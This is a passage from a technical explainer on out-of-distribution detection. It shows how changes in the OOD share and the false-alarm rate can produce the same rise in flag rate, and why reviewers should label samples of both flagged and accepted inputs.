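$$f(1-\pi) + r\pi$$

A change in f, r or π can therefore change the flag rate. Suppose 1% of inputs are normally OOD and the rule from the earlier table flags 8.7% of all inputs, but the flag rate then rises to 15.2%. The next table gives two explanations that fit this rise equally well.

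| | New classes have arrived | Known classes look different |
|---|---|---|
| OOD share | 10% | 1% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 14.5% |
| Flags per 10,000 inputs | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| OOD inputs expected among 200 flagged ones | 105 | 11 |
| OOD inputs expected among 200 accepted ones | 5 | Fewer than 1 |

A person can easily tell new classes from darker pictures by looking at 200 randomly chosen flagged inputs. The distinction matters because new classes may call for new labels and a larger codebook, while darker pictures call for retraining on dark pictures or a new calibration set. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues for detectors that identify the kind of shift instead of giving a yes or no. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns that both kinds can occur together when an autonomous system's operation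 changes. For example, a car that moves to another country may encounter both different light and unfamiliar road signs.

The flag rate can stay steady even when the data change. If the detector flags only 5% of a new class because most of its images receive valid codes, and that class grows from 0% to 10% of inputs, the flag rate falls from 8% to 7.7%. Labelling some accepted inputs is the only direct way to find such misses, but it takes more work because they are rare. If 0.2% of accepted inputs are OOD, a reviewer has to check about 500 to find one.

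Reviewers need a clear definition of the known classes to label the data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as a new class or as an unusual example of the known animal class, and two reviewers who disagree will report different false-alarm rates for the same detector.
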